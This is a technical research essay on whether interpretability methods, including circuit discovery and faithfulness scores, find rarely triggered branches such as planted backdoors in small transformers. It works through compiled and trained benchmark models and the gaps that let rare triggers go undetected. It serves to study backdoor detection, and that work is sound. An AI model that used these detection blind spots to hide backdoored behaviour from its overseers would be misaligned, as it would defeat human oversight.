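p = 0.28 × 0.19 × 0.271 ≈ 0.0144,

or about one sum in 69. With two six-digit numbers, p rises to about 2.1%, because the plus sign no longer takes up a place in the second group.

At this frequency, a tester who knew nothing about the trigger would have a 99% chance of setting off the branch by trying 320 random sums. A circuit search on 256 random sums would include three or four triggered ones on average. The notebook presents the program as evidence that testing a model with prompts is ineffective for finding backdoors, but the program would support that claim only if its trigger were much rarer, like the one-in-10,000 trigger in the earlier digit-sum example.

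The notebook calls the program a transformer but never produces any weights. It runs the program in RASPy, Sasha Rush's Python version of RASP, which carries out the operations directly, so there is no network on which to try circuit discovery.

Tracr would not accept the program as written, either, because one of the program's helper functions combines selectors with "and" and "or", which Lindner and colleagues don't allow. The difficulty is mainly with "or". Suppose a head adds the scores of two selectors. A position that meets both conditions scores 2, and one that meets only one condition scores 1. After the head multiplies the scores by 100 and takes exponentials, nearly all the weight goes to the positions that score 2, but "or" should give both kinds of position equal weight.

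The programmer can work around this by merging variables. For example, a single variable could represent both the position and the symbol there. With eleven positions and eleven symbols, the merged variable needs 121 directions, while two separate variables need 22 in total.

### Setting the trigger frequency exactly

An experimenter could write a simpler version of the same idea for Tracr and choose p. The design below is based on how Tracr works, not on an experiment.

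Suppose the input is always two three-digit numbers, with zeros allowed in front, so that there are exactly a million sums. For each of the six digit places, the experimenter makes a list of digits that count towards the trigger. A lookup table marks each place 1 if its digit is on the list and 0 if not. An attention head averages the marks, and a flag comes on if the average is 1. A final lookup table changes the answer when the flag is on. If all sums are equally likely, then

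p = (n₁/10) × (n₂/10) × … × (n₆/10),

where n₁ is the number of digits on the list for the first place, and so on. With one digit on the list at four places and all ten at the other two, p is 1 in 10,000, and exactly 100 of the million sums set off the branch. Adding a second digit to one of the short lists doubles p.

Changing the lists changes only the entries in a lookup table. The network keeps the same number of layers and heads, so its size could not explain why a search found the branch at one value of p and missed it at another. The experimenter could also keep the weights fixed and vary how often triggered sums appear in the data, so that only p changes.

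At 1,000 inputs a second, the experimenter could run all million inputs in about 17 minutes. This would give the exact faithfulness of any circuit, measured separately on triggered and ordinary sums. Interchange interventions are harder to test exhaustively because they use pairs of inputs. A million inputs make a trillion pairs, which would take over 30 years at the same speed. Two-digit numbers give only 10,000 inputs and 100 million pairs, which would take a little over a day.

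### What a search would do with the compiled branch

A compiled model would properly test whether a search misses a branch that never fires on the sampled inputs, but not whether the search discards a branch whose average effect is too small.

Unused edges in a compiled model have no effect at all, which is why ACDC could recover its two circuits at any threshold above zero. An edge that matters on one input in 10,000 has a tiny average effect, but if the sample contains even one trigger, the experimenter can set the threshold low enough to keep the branch without keeping any unused edges. That wouldn't work in a trained network, where many other edges have small effects too.

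If the sample contains no trigger, the result depends on the type of ablation and on how the program stores its flag. Resampling replaces "off" with "off", so the search finds no effect and drops the edge, as it did with the position information. Zero ablation also has no effect if the flag is stored as a number, because "off" is already 0.

But by default, Tracr makes variables categorical, with one direction for "off" and another for "on". On ordinary inputs the "off" direction holds 1, and zero ablation sets it to 0. The final lookup table then receives neither value, so no entry matches and it outputs no answer. Cutting the edge would therefore ruin the output on every input, and the search would keep the edge even if no input contained the trigger. An experimenter who used zero ablation on such a model might conclude that rare branches are easy to find, when the result came from how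 the compiler encodes "off".

The size of the components being searched also matters. When two lookup tables belong in the same layer, Tracr merges them into one MLP. A search that treats each MLP as a single component would keep the branch's table because it shares an MLP with a table for ordinary addition. The experimenter would need to score individual neurons or directions to see whether the search had found the branch itself. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on individual neurons in their Tracr models, and it kept only the neurons that the programs needed.

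### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Most of the weights in a compiled model are zero, and its variables never overlap. A planted branch has its own directions and usually its own attention heads, so someone might notice it just by reading the weights. In trained networks, features often share directions (superposition), and a branch may share components with the rest of the computation.

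In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) took advantage of the tidy weights of compiled transformers. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to recover each program from its compiled weights. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

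This approach is relevant to rare branches because the decompiler reads the network's weights without running it, so it receives the branch's weights however rarely the branch fires. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest backdoor detection as future work, but they did not test it, and they warn that trained weights are dense and unstructured compared with compiled ones. Checking the recovered program would also depend on how often the branch fires. When Thurnherr and Riesen grouped their programs by function, they treated two programs as the same if their outputs matched on 1,000 inputs. That test would usually miss a difference as rare as one input in 10,000.

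Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. They added a single matrix that reduces the residual stream to fewer dimensions, and left the other weights unchanged. They trained the matrix to match the original model's final output and its output at every layer. The "fraction of x" model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. With 8 dimensions, the compressed model mostly kept separate directions for the variables it needed, dropped the tokens that don't affect the answer, and made the position directions overlap.

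The compressed model doesn't always follow the original program exactly. One compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original model used a separate direction for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number.

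Compression could also damage a rare branch. Training used 300,000 batches of 256 inputs, about 77 million inputs in total. If p were 1 in 10,000 and the inputs were random, about 7,700 of them would contain the trigger, but they would count for only a ten-thousandth of the average loss that training minimizes. Compression discards features that contribute little, so an experimenter would have to check that the branch still worked afterwards.

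Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum standard for an interpretability method, which seems right for rare branches. If a search can't find a branch that has its own clean directions, there is little reason to trust it on a messier network. But finding it would be only weak evidence that the search works on trained models.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

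No published study appears to have varied how often a planted branch fires and measured whether circuit discovery finds it, in either compiled or trained networks. The tools for such an experiment have been available since 2023, and the networks would be tiny.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used RASP to hard-code six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. If every number were drawn at random from 1 to 10, the answer would be yes for only 10!/10¹⁰ of the lists, or about 0.036%. That answer would be rare, but it doesn't come from a rarely triggered branch, because the network has to sort or count the numbers whatever the list contains. Sun and Toneva also had a different goal, which was to test whether they could tell from the networks' internal activations which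 ones used the same method.

Some people have built backdoors by hand to resist discovery. These would make a poor first test, because a search might miss them for reasons unrelated to how rarely they fire.

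## Transformers trained to follow a specified circuit

A researcher can choose a circuit in advance and train a network by gradient descent, with a penalty whenever its internal workings depart from that circuit. This is a compromise between compiling a transformer, which gives a known circuit but unrealistic weights, and ordinary training, which gives realistic weights but leaves the circuit unknown.

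### Training on swapped activations

Geiger and colleagues introduced the basic technique, which they call interchange intervention training. The researcher writes a high-level model and matches each of its variables to some components of an untrained network. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a base input, a source input and a variable V.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, with V set to its value on the source.
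3. Run the network on the base, with the matching components set to their values on the source.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the high-level model's.

The total penalty is

Σ Loss(high-level output after the swap, network output after the swap),

summed over pairs of inputs. If it is zero for every possible pair, all the matched swaps agree, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Later work still relies on this guarantee, including *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025). But researchers train on a sample of pairs, so the network may not follow the high-level model on other inputs.

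In one of the original experiments, each input was a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network should report: 0 to 3 meant top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The training images left out certain digits in each position (for example, there was never a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right), and the test images put them back. A network trained on swaps had an IIA of 99.47% on the training data but only 16.88% on the test images.

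Geiger and colleagues largely fixed this by also swapping activations between positions, so that the network had to handle a 1 from the bottom left as if it were at the top right. IIA on the test images rose to 94.85%. They could do this because they knew which digits were missing and that the network should process a digit the same way in every position. The shift between training and test images was also much larger than the shift from leaving out one rare trigger. Still, a network can follow its high-level model almost perfectly on its training distribution and hardly at all elsewhere.

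### Components outside the circuit

Gupta and colleagues found another problem with the method. It never swaps components that don't match any variable. In their example, the high-level model computes 3x + 2, and only one of the network's three components belongs to the circuit.

With invented numbers, suppose component A computes 3x, B computes x and C computes −x, and the network adds all three and then adds 2. B and C cancel, so every answer is correct. Only A belongs to the circuit. Take a base of 1 and a source of 5:

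- Swapping A gives 15 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 17, which is also what the high-level model gives.
- Swapping B gives 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9, although the right answer for the base is 5.

Training swaps only A, so the penalty is zero, even though B and C both affect the output. A circuit search that kept B would reflect the network correctly, but B would count as an error against the reference circuit.

The strict version of the method adds a penalty for swaps outside the circuit:

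Σ Loss(correct output for the base, network output after swapping an outside component).

In the example, swapping B gives 9 when the correct output is 5, so training would push the network to stop using B. A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. The full method also penalizes wrong answers when nothing is swapped, as in ordinary training.

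In a later account of the project, Gupta argues that the original guarantee was weaker than it sounded. The formal definition that Geiger and colleagues cite requires agreement under interventions on every part of the network, including parts outside the circuit. Gupta had the language model Claude write out a counterexample in which the penalty is exactly zero but changing one component outside the circuit flips the output.

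Contrary to Gupta's claim, the strict penalty fills only part of this gap. The definition covers setting a component to any value, while the strict penalty uses only values that the component takes on some training input. A component that is zero on every training input, such as a branch whose trigger never came up in training, would therefore go unpenalized, however much it could change the output on other inputs.

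### The InterpBench collection

Gupta and colleagues used the strict method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers. The circuits for 85 of them come from RASP programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing dataset. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed for sentences like the one about Mary and John.

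In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) describe that dataset, which contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. They hoped language models could write the programs, but GPT-4 got only 49 right, so they wrote the rest by hand. Their automatic checks compared each program with an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, then compared the compiled transformer with the program on the same inputs. A mistake that affects 1 input in 10,000 would pass such a check about 90% of the time. Such a mistake matters less for InterpBench, because Gupta and colleagues used the compiled transformer's output as the correct answer. The new network should therefore learn the mistake along with the rest of the program, although the written description of the task would be slightly wrong.

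The trained transformers are larger than the compiled ones, with up to four attention heads per layer instead of the usual one or two, so some heads have no part in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues matched each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. They trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, depending on the task, and validated on another random sample one fifth as large.

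They evaluated 16 of the program-based models in detail. They trained each one until it reached 100% on both IIA and strict IIA on the validation data. Strict IIA is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

### Whether the models are realistic

Gupta and colleagues tested realism by comparing compiled transformers, transformers trained with the strict method, and ordinarily trained transformers on the same tasks. They ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their average activations, and measured the remaining accuracy. If a planted model is realistic, its accuracy should vary with the threshold much as the ordinary model's does. Over five tasks, the average correlation with ordinary models was 0.80 for the strict models and 0.57 for the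 compiled ones.

They also compared the distribution of weights in one MLP on the "fraction of x" task. The divergence from the ordinary model was 0.16 for the strict model and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 means identical distributions. Circuits in strict models were generally harder to recover with ACDC than those in compiled models, as we would expect if the strict models are messier.

These results make InterpBench a better test than compiled models, but similar weights don't imply similar circuits. Models trained with the original, non-strict method were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures, which makes sense because ordinary training doesn't force most components to do nothing.

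### How circuit discovery methods compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 models: ACDC, subnetwork probing on components, subnetwork probing on edges, EAP and EAP-IG. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge without cutting it. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs. For each method and model, they measured the area under the curve for edges, as in the earlier tests on Tracr models.

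The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counted as half.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

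ACDC was clearly better than EAP and component-level probing, and statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Its advantage over edge-level probing was significant but tiny. The p-values look too small for the Mann–Whitney U-test that Gupta and colleagues name, which would give about 0.02 for an effect of 0.742 with 16 scores on each side. The p-values are consistent with a paired test, which compares two methods model by model and is appropriate here because every method ran on the same models.

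Some of ACDC's advantage may come from how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the strict models were very small, possibly because they trained the models to 100%. Small gradients would put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage because both depend on gradients, but they would not affect ACDC, which directly measures the effect of cutting each edge.

Mueller and colleagues borrowed the approach for MIB, their benchmark. Most of MIB uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows, so they also trained one new InterpBench-style model on the Mary and John task. It has six layers of four heads and took 70 hours to train. One version of EAP-IG did best, with an area of 0.81, and plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Measuring each edge's effect exactly gave 0.28, which is lower than the 0.44 from random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest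 this could be because the exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. They didn't test ACDC, but the result suggests that direct measurement is not always better than gradients, even when we know the circuit.

We would learn little about a rare branch from any of these scores, because the area under the curve is an average over the circuit's edges. If a circuit has 20 edges, and a method ranks 18 of them perfectly but does no better than chance on the two that make up a branch, the method still scores 0.95.

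### What a perfect validation score guarantees

Scoring a search against a reference circuit requires confidence that the network uses that circuit. For compiled models, this confidence comes from how the compiler works, but for InterpBench models it comes from sampled tests, which can miss behavior that occurs only on untested inputs.

Gupta and colleagues say that strict training makes the components outside the circuit constant on the task distribution, but not necessarily on other inputs. Even on the task distribution, the tests can't rule out rare failures. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The validation sets had between 4,000 and 24,000 inputs, so with one test per input, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,300 for the smallest set and 1 in 8,000 for the largest.

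The true limits are probably looser. Training stopped when the validation score reached 100%, which makes a lucky pass more likely. The original code also tested only one variable in each validation batch, according to Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), who extended the method in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. If those batches held 512 inputs, as in training, a set of 4,000 would give about eight batches. A circuit with four variables would then get roughly 1,000 swaps per variable, which would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 340.

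If the program has a branch that fires on 1 input in 10,000, the chance that the validation set contains no trigger is 67% for 4,000 inputs and 9% for 24,000. The network could therefore fail to learn the branch and still get a perfect score. A circuit discovery method that correctly found no branch in this network would then be penalised for missing it. The network could also have learned some rare behaviour that isn't in the program, and a method that correctly found it would be penalised for a false positive.

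Gupta and colleagues' own results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. One of the 16 models extracts the unique tokens from a string. It reached 100% strict IIA on its validation data, but in a later test, swapping one component outside the circuit changed its answer 4% of the time. The later test may have used a different mix of inputs, in which case the perfect score depended on the mix.

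Some of the 69 models added afterwards fall short of 100% even on validation data. The lowest IIA is 99.90% and the lowest strict IIA is 99.62%, so in the worst cases about 1 swap in 1,000 fails inside the circuit and 1 in 265 outside it. A branch that fires less often than this could be entirely wrong without being noticeable in these scores.

The guarantee also depends on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the circuit with its average, all at once, in each of the 16 models, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it was 52.5% and zero. The zero, for the "fraction of x" model, is partly due to a strict tolerance, because 84% of the answers were within 0.25 of the right one, though that is still a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Several of these reference circuits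 would therefore do badly on a test of faithfulness.

One possible reason is that strict training swapped only one outside component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that the network could learn to use several outside components as backups for one another, so that swapping any one of them made no difference. They changed the method to swap a random set of outside components together, half of them on average, and Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 later models.

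A researcher could check a planted branch much more thoroughly by testing the network on inputs that trigger it. If 3,000 such inputs produce no failures, the failure rate on the branch is probably below 1 in 1,000, however rare the trigger is in ordinary data. These tests wouldn't reveal extra behaviour with an unknown trigger, but if the task is small enough, the researcher can try every input. With three symbols and ten positions, there are 59,049 possible inputs.

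### Programs whose output depends on a rare condition

Most InterpBench programs do the same thing to every input, such as squaring each number in a list. A few have conditions that inputs may rarely meet. One program reverses a list if it is sorted in ascending order and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Others check whether all the elements are equal or all even.

The sorting program is the closest to a planted branch. A list of n different numbers in random order has a 1/n! chance of being sorted this way, which is 1 in 120 for five numbers and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. The trained model has an accuracy of 100% and an IIA of 99.945%, so about 1 swap in 1,800 fails. The model could get every long sorted list wrong and still have these scores.

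The overall trigger frequency can be misleading when lists vary in length. Thurnherr and Scheurer tested their programs on lists of one to ten elements. If every length is equally likely and each element is one of ten numbers, about 11% of lists have all their elements equal, but 99% of those have only one or two elements. The chance that a list of ten has all its elements equal is one in a billion. The score would therefore show only that the model handles short lists.

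In programs that check whether all elements are equal or all are even, as in the permutation task, "yes" is a rare answer, but no separate branch produces it.

Other programs make an exception for particular tokens. For example, one replaces a specific token with another, and one reverses every word except those on a list. When a program treats each token separately, Tracr can put both the ordinary rule and the exception in one MLP, which InterpBench counts as a single component. A search could then get a perfect score after detecting only the ordinary rule.

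Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models that were public in 2024 and found that some did not work as intended and others were trained on tasks that only required memorization. They considered five tasks the most robust, and none of these has an obviously rare condition.

### Several circuits in one MLP

Anders and Garriga-Alonso went on to train transformers that contain more than one known circuit. They used four tasks:

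- deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced
- deciding whether it has more left brackets than right ones
- removing consecutive duplicates from a string of letters
- removing every letter that has appeared before

Each input starts with a token that identifies the task. The circuits have separate attention heads but share an MLP, so the researchers hoped that individual neurons would take part in several tasks, as they often do in language models. They ran out of time to test this.

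This is a promising design for a rare branch. The task token works like a trigger because it determines which computation the network should carry out, and the researcher knows which heads belong to each task. With two tasks in equal proportion, p is 1/2, but an experimenter could make one task as rare as desired in the data given to a circuit search, without changing the trained network. The shared MLP would make the test harder than in a compiled model, where each variable has its own directions.

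The validation set had 2,000 inputs per circuit. By the same 3/n rule, a perfect score on a task would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 670. This limit would hold for the rare task as well as the common one, because each task gets its own 2,000 inputs.

Gupta later called the whole line of work elegant but useless, because it took so long to get working on small programs and because the number of interventions grows exponentially in a naive implementation. This is a strong objection to planting circuits in large models, but it matters less for rare branches, since a small network with one branch would be enough for a first test.

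### Why the trigger has to be common in training

A network is unlikely to learn a rare branch from random data. If p is 1 in 10,000, a training set of 120,000 inputs contains about 12 triggers, and a set of 20,000 contains about 2. With batches of 512, about one batch in 20 contains a trigger. Ignoring the branch would add almost nothing to the training loss, and a network could fit the training data perfectly by memorizing the 12 examples without learning the rule.

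Anders and Garriga-Alonso had a milder version of this problem with the bracket task. Random strings of brackets are almost always unbalanced, so a transformer can get about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". To prevent this, they built a training set in which at least a quarter of the strings were balanced.

Swaps have the same difficulty, because the network can learn which components carry the trigger signal only from pairs in which one input has the trigger and the other doesn't. Only about 2 in 10,000 random pairs meet this condition, but the share rises to half when half the inputs have the trigger. Mueller and colleagues also warn that a naive choice of source inputs can leave out crucial cases.

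The experimenter would also need near misses. Suppose the trigger is 7, 3, 9, 1, as in the digit-sum example, and training uses equal numbers of triggered and random inputs. The network might learn to respond to 7, 3, 9 and ignore the fourth digit. It would then be right on every triggered input and wrong on only 0.09% of random ones, but the branch would fire ten times as often as intended. Including many inputs that begin with 7, 3, 9 but have a fourth digit other than 1 would penalize this. Anders and Garriga-Alonso did something similar with the brackets. A balanced string must have equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the right ones can't outnumber the left at any point. They had half their strings fail exactly one of these tests, so that swaps would be more likely to change the answer.

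Once the branch works, the experimenter can make the trigger rare again in the data used for circuit discovery. However, a network trained with the trigger in half its inputs may devote more components to the branch, or give it a stronger signal, than one trained with the trigger in only a few. The branch might then be easier to find than one learned from a few examples. To test this, the experimenter would have to train several networks with different trigger frequencies and run circuit discovery on each using the same data.

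## Whether faithfulness scores prefer the right circuit when it is known

Planted models can test faithfulness scores in addition to search methods. Without running a search, a researcher can damage the known circuit in different ways and check whether the original scores higher than the damaged versions. Researchers use these scores to choose among the circuits that searches return. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran this test on ten InterpBench models and on four language-model tasks whose circuits people had worked out by hand.

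### Two scores for circuits of the same size

The researchers made variants of each reference circuit by replacing some of its edges with the same number from outside it. They replaced either a single edge or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the edges, and made 30 random versions at each level. All the circuits for a task are therefore the same size, so none can score better just by keeping more of the network.

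Each circuit gets two scores. The first, validation faithfulness, is

F = −(average KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's output)

over 100 prompts. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical, so the best possible F is 0. The researchers computed F with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.

The second score, Q, measures behaviour on 100 different prompts. For the InterpBench models, Q is the share of the full network's answers, including its mistakes, that the circuit reproduces. Q always uses resampling. The ten reference circuits have a Q between 97.33% and 100%, and Q generally falls as more of their edges are replaced.

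A misranking is a pair of circuits in which the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

### How often the worse circuit scored higher

The first four rows of the table give the share of misranked pairs when both circuits are variants. The last row compares the reference with its variants. The pooled rates for all ten tasks are calculated from the published counts.

| InterpBench task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
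|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 25.1% |
| Task 25 | 16.3% | 21.6% | 48.1% |
| Task 93 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 70.1% |
| All ten tasks | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| All ten, reference against variant | 2.8% | 4.7% | 30.5% |

Task 2 has the lowest rate under resampling and Task 25 the highest. For pairs misranked under resampling, choosing the circuit with the higher F lowered Q by a median of only 0.52 percentage points, although the loss was at least 5 points in about a quarter of them.

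Zero ablation did much worse. On task 93, choosing the wrong variant lost an average of 55 points. The reference circuit for that task agrees with the network on 99.89% of answers, but it had a lower F than all 30 variants with three quarters of their edges replaced, which agree with the network on only about 11%.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with circuits found by real searches. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing 30 times each on every task, and cut each resulting circuit to the size of the reference. Under resampling, the misranking rate on InterpBench ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for subnetwork probing. On the four language-model tasks, it ranged from 13.2% for subnetwork probing to 24.4% for EAP-IG.

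The InterpBench rates look low partly because the circuits in about 38% of pairs were equally good (they had the same Q) and so could not be misranked. Of the other pairs, F ranked the worse circuit first in 14%.

However, many of these misrankings may be noise. The median loss on InterpBench was 0.11 points, or three of the 2,700 answers each circuit gave (nine per prompt for 100 prompts, with replacement values from three other prompts each time). Another sample of 100 prompts could easily reverse the order. The loss reached 5 points in only 2 of the 1,310 misranked pairs.

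### Context distortion

Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, even though those components still compute as usual. The researchers call this context distortion, and an invented example shows how it can give a worse circuit a better faithfulness score.

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components, subtracts 4, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. Component A outputs 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half. Component B always outputs 3. We compare two circuits of the same size, one that keeps only A and one that keeps only B.

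| | Total when A's true output is 2 | Total when A's true output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 (yes) | −1 (no) |
| Keep A, resample B | 1 (yes) | −1 (no) |
| Keep A, set B to zero | −2 (no) | −4 (no) |
| Keep B, resample A | 1 or −1 at random | 1 or −1 at random |
| Keep B, set A to zero | −1 (no) | −1 (no) |

With resampling, the circuit that keeps A gets every answer right and the circuit that keeps B gets half of them right, so Q is 100% for the first and 50% for the second. With zero ablation, the circuit that keeps A is off by 3 on every input, while the circuit that keeps B is off by 2 on half of the inputs and right on the rest. F is therefore higher for the circuit that keeps B, even though B carries no information about the input. Component A works properly in both cases, but the final sum also needs the constant 3, which zero ablation removes.

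Strict training allows components outside the circuit to output a constant. Resampling preserves these constants, while zero ablation removes them, and the reference circuits were never guaranteed to work without them. This probably explains much of the zero-ablation result on InterpBench.

Resampling can distort the context too, because a value from another prompt may not fit with the rest of the computation on the current one. To test whether this causes misrankings, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results, half of them from resampling. In every pair, Q differed by at least 0.5 points and F put the wrong circuit first on both sets of prompts. The researchers then did the following:

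1. They recorded the intact network's signals on each prompt.
2. They picked some components at random and gave them back their true inputs wherever the circuit test had replaced them.
3. They recomputed F for both circuits, leaving the circuits and all other replacements unchanged.
4. They counted the case as repaired if the better circuit now had the higher F on both sets of prompts.

For each of the 100 cases, they tried restoring up to 50 random selections of the eligible components, ranging from 80% of them down to 5%, and repaired 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

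The result of 96 out of 100 is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence than it appears, because with 50 attempts per case, some change to the inputs might reverse almost any close ranking. The researchers ran no matched random controls. They could have applied the same search to correctly ranked pairs to see how often it reversed them.

### Where average faithfulness works

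Under resampling, F distinguishes working circuits from badly broken ones well. It misranked only 50 of the 1,769 comparisons between an InterpBench reference and a variant, and the variants in those 50 all lost less than 5 points. It misranked no variant with at least half of its edges replaced on any of the 14 tasks.

Another complaint about average faithfulness is that a circuit with a good average can score very badly on individual inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that this is largely benign. It measures unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the network's, so the same error produces a much higher unfaithfulness when the network's effect is small. For example, a circuit whose effect is off by 0.2 has an unfaithfulness of 0.05 if the network's effect is 4, but 2 if the network's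 effect is 0.1.

A circuit that is missing the branch can get the same score as the harmless case. In the digit-sum example, the network has a margin of 5 on triggered inputs, and the circuit without the branch has a margin of −5. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore −1, and its unfaithfulness is again 2. A researcher who dismissed all such scores as harmless would overlook the missing branch. The two cases differ in absolute error, which is 10 here and 0.2 in the harmless case.

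Average faithfulness needs only the network and some prompts, so researchers can use it without a reference circuit, and a search can optimize it directly. Weighting inputs by how often they occur is also reasonable for explaining what a network usually does. Q is not an obvious replacement, since it is also an average and ignores any change that leaves the answer the same.

### What the test would do with a rare branch

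Suppose one of these models had a planted branch that fires on 1 prompt in 1,000. About 90% of sets of 100 prompts would contain no trigger. On such a set, a circuit with the branch and an otherwise identical circuit without it would have the same Q. The experiment would record a tie and not a misranking, even though one circuit is missing the branch.

If one trigger appeared and the branch changed one of the nine answers on that prompt, Q would move by 0.11 points. The median loss among the misranked search results is the same size and could easily be noise.

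More prompts would reduce the noise, but F and Q might then both be higher for the wrong circuit. Suppose one circuit includes the branch but gets 0.2% of ordinary prompts wrong because the branch's edges replaced others. A second circuit of the same size leaves out the branch and gets every ordinary prompt right. Q is then about 99.8% for the first circuit and 99.9% for the second. If F is also higher for the second, the experiment counts the ranking as correct. The published misranking rates therefore don't show how well faithfulness scores rank circuits that differ in a rare branch. To find out, the researchers would need to measure Q separately on triggered prompts.

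### Model errors as a rare behaviour

A language model's mistakes are a natural example of rare behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce them. Given 100,000 prompts like the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name for 884, or 0.88%. The researchers measured how often the published circuit of 26 attention heads, and circuits from three search methods, chose the same name as the full model. The table shows the results with mean ablation. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

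| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |

The published circuit and the EAP-IG circuit agree with the model almost equally often overall, but the EAP-IG circuit reproduces nearly three times as many of the model's errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of these errors, whereas the circuits usually give the right answer where the model gives the wrong one.

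Rarity is only part of the reason. When the language model Gemma 2 was tested on a set of difficult science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were wrong answers. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

Errors also tend to be close calls, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several gaps on question-answering tasks shrank, and in one case the circuit did better on the errors. The gaps on the Mary and John task remained.

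When errors were given more weight during discovery, making up half of the total in ACDC, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Giving extra weight to triggered inputs might involve the same trade-off.

The researchers added specific attention heads, at specific places in the sentence, to the published circuit. They chose 63 of 3,574 possible additions and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors.

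Adding the heads made the circuit reproduce 137 more of the model's errors, but it also made the circuit miss 106 answers that the model got right. Agreement with the model rose by only 31 sentences in 26,000, or about 0.1 percentage points, even though the added heads account for most of the model's mistakes. Some of the computation missing from the original circuit involved the object being given. When the researchers fed the added heads information from a sentence with "snack" in place of the original object, the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

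This is the clearest evidence from a real language model that a circuit can score high on average while missing a computation that decides the answer on about 1% of inputs. This case differs from a planted branch because the errors have no single known trigger. The added heads may be active on every sentence and change the answer only when the choice is close.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full model on all 100,000 prompts, then tested the circuits on every error but only 10,000 of the correct answers. The same sampling design would work for a planted branch if the researcher could recognise the branch's output, as Zhang and colleagues could recognise a wrong name. For a branch that fires on 1 input in 1,000, running the full model on 100,000 inputs would find about 100 triggered inputs.

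### Circuits that change from run to run

When a branch appears in one circuit and not in another, the difference may mean nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which compared circuits for common and rare tokens, suggests that this is true of most differences. In its main task, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers repeated each search three times, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the edges differed even between runs on the same frequency band. But in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

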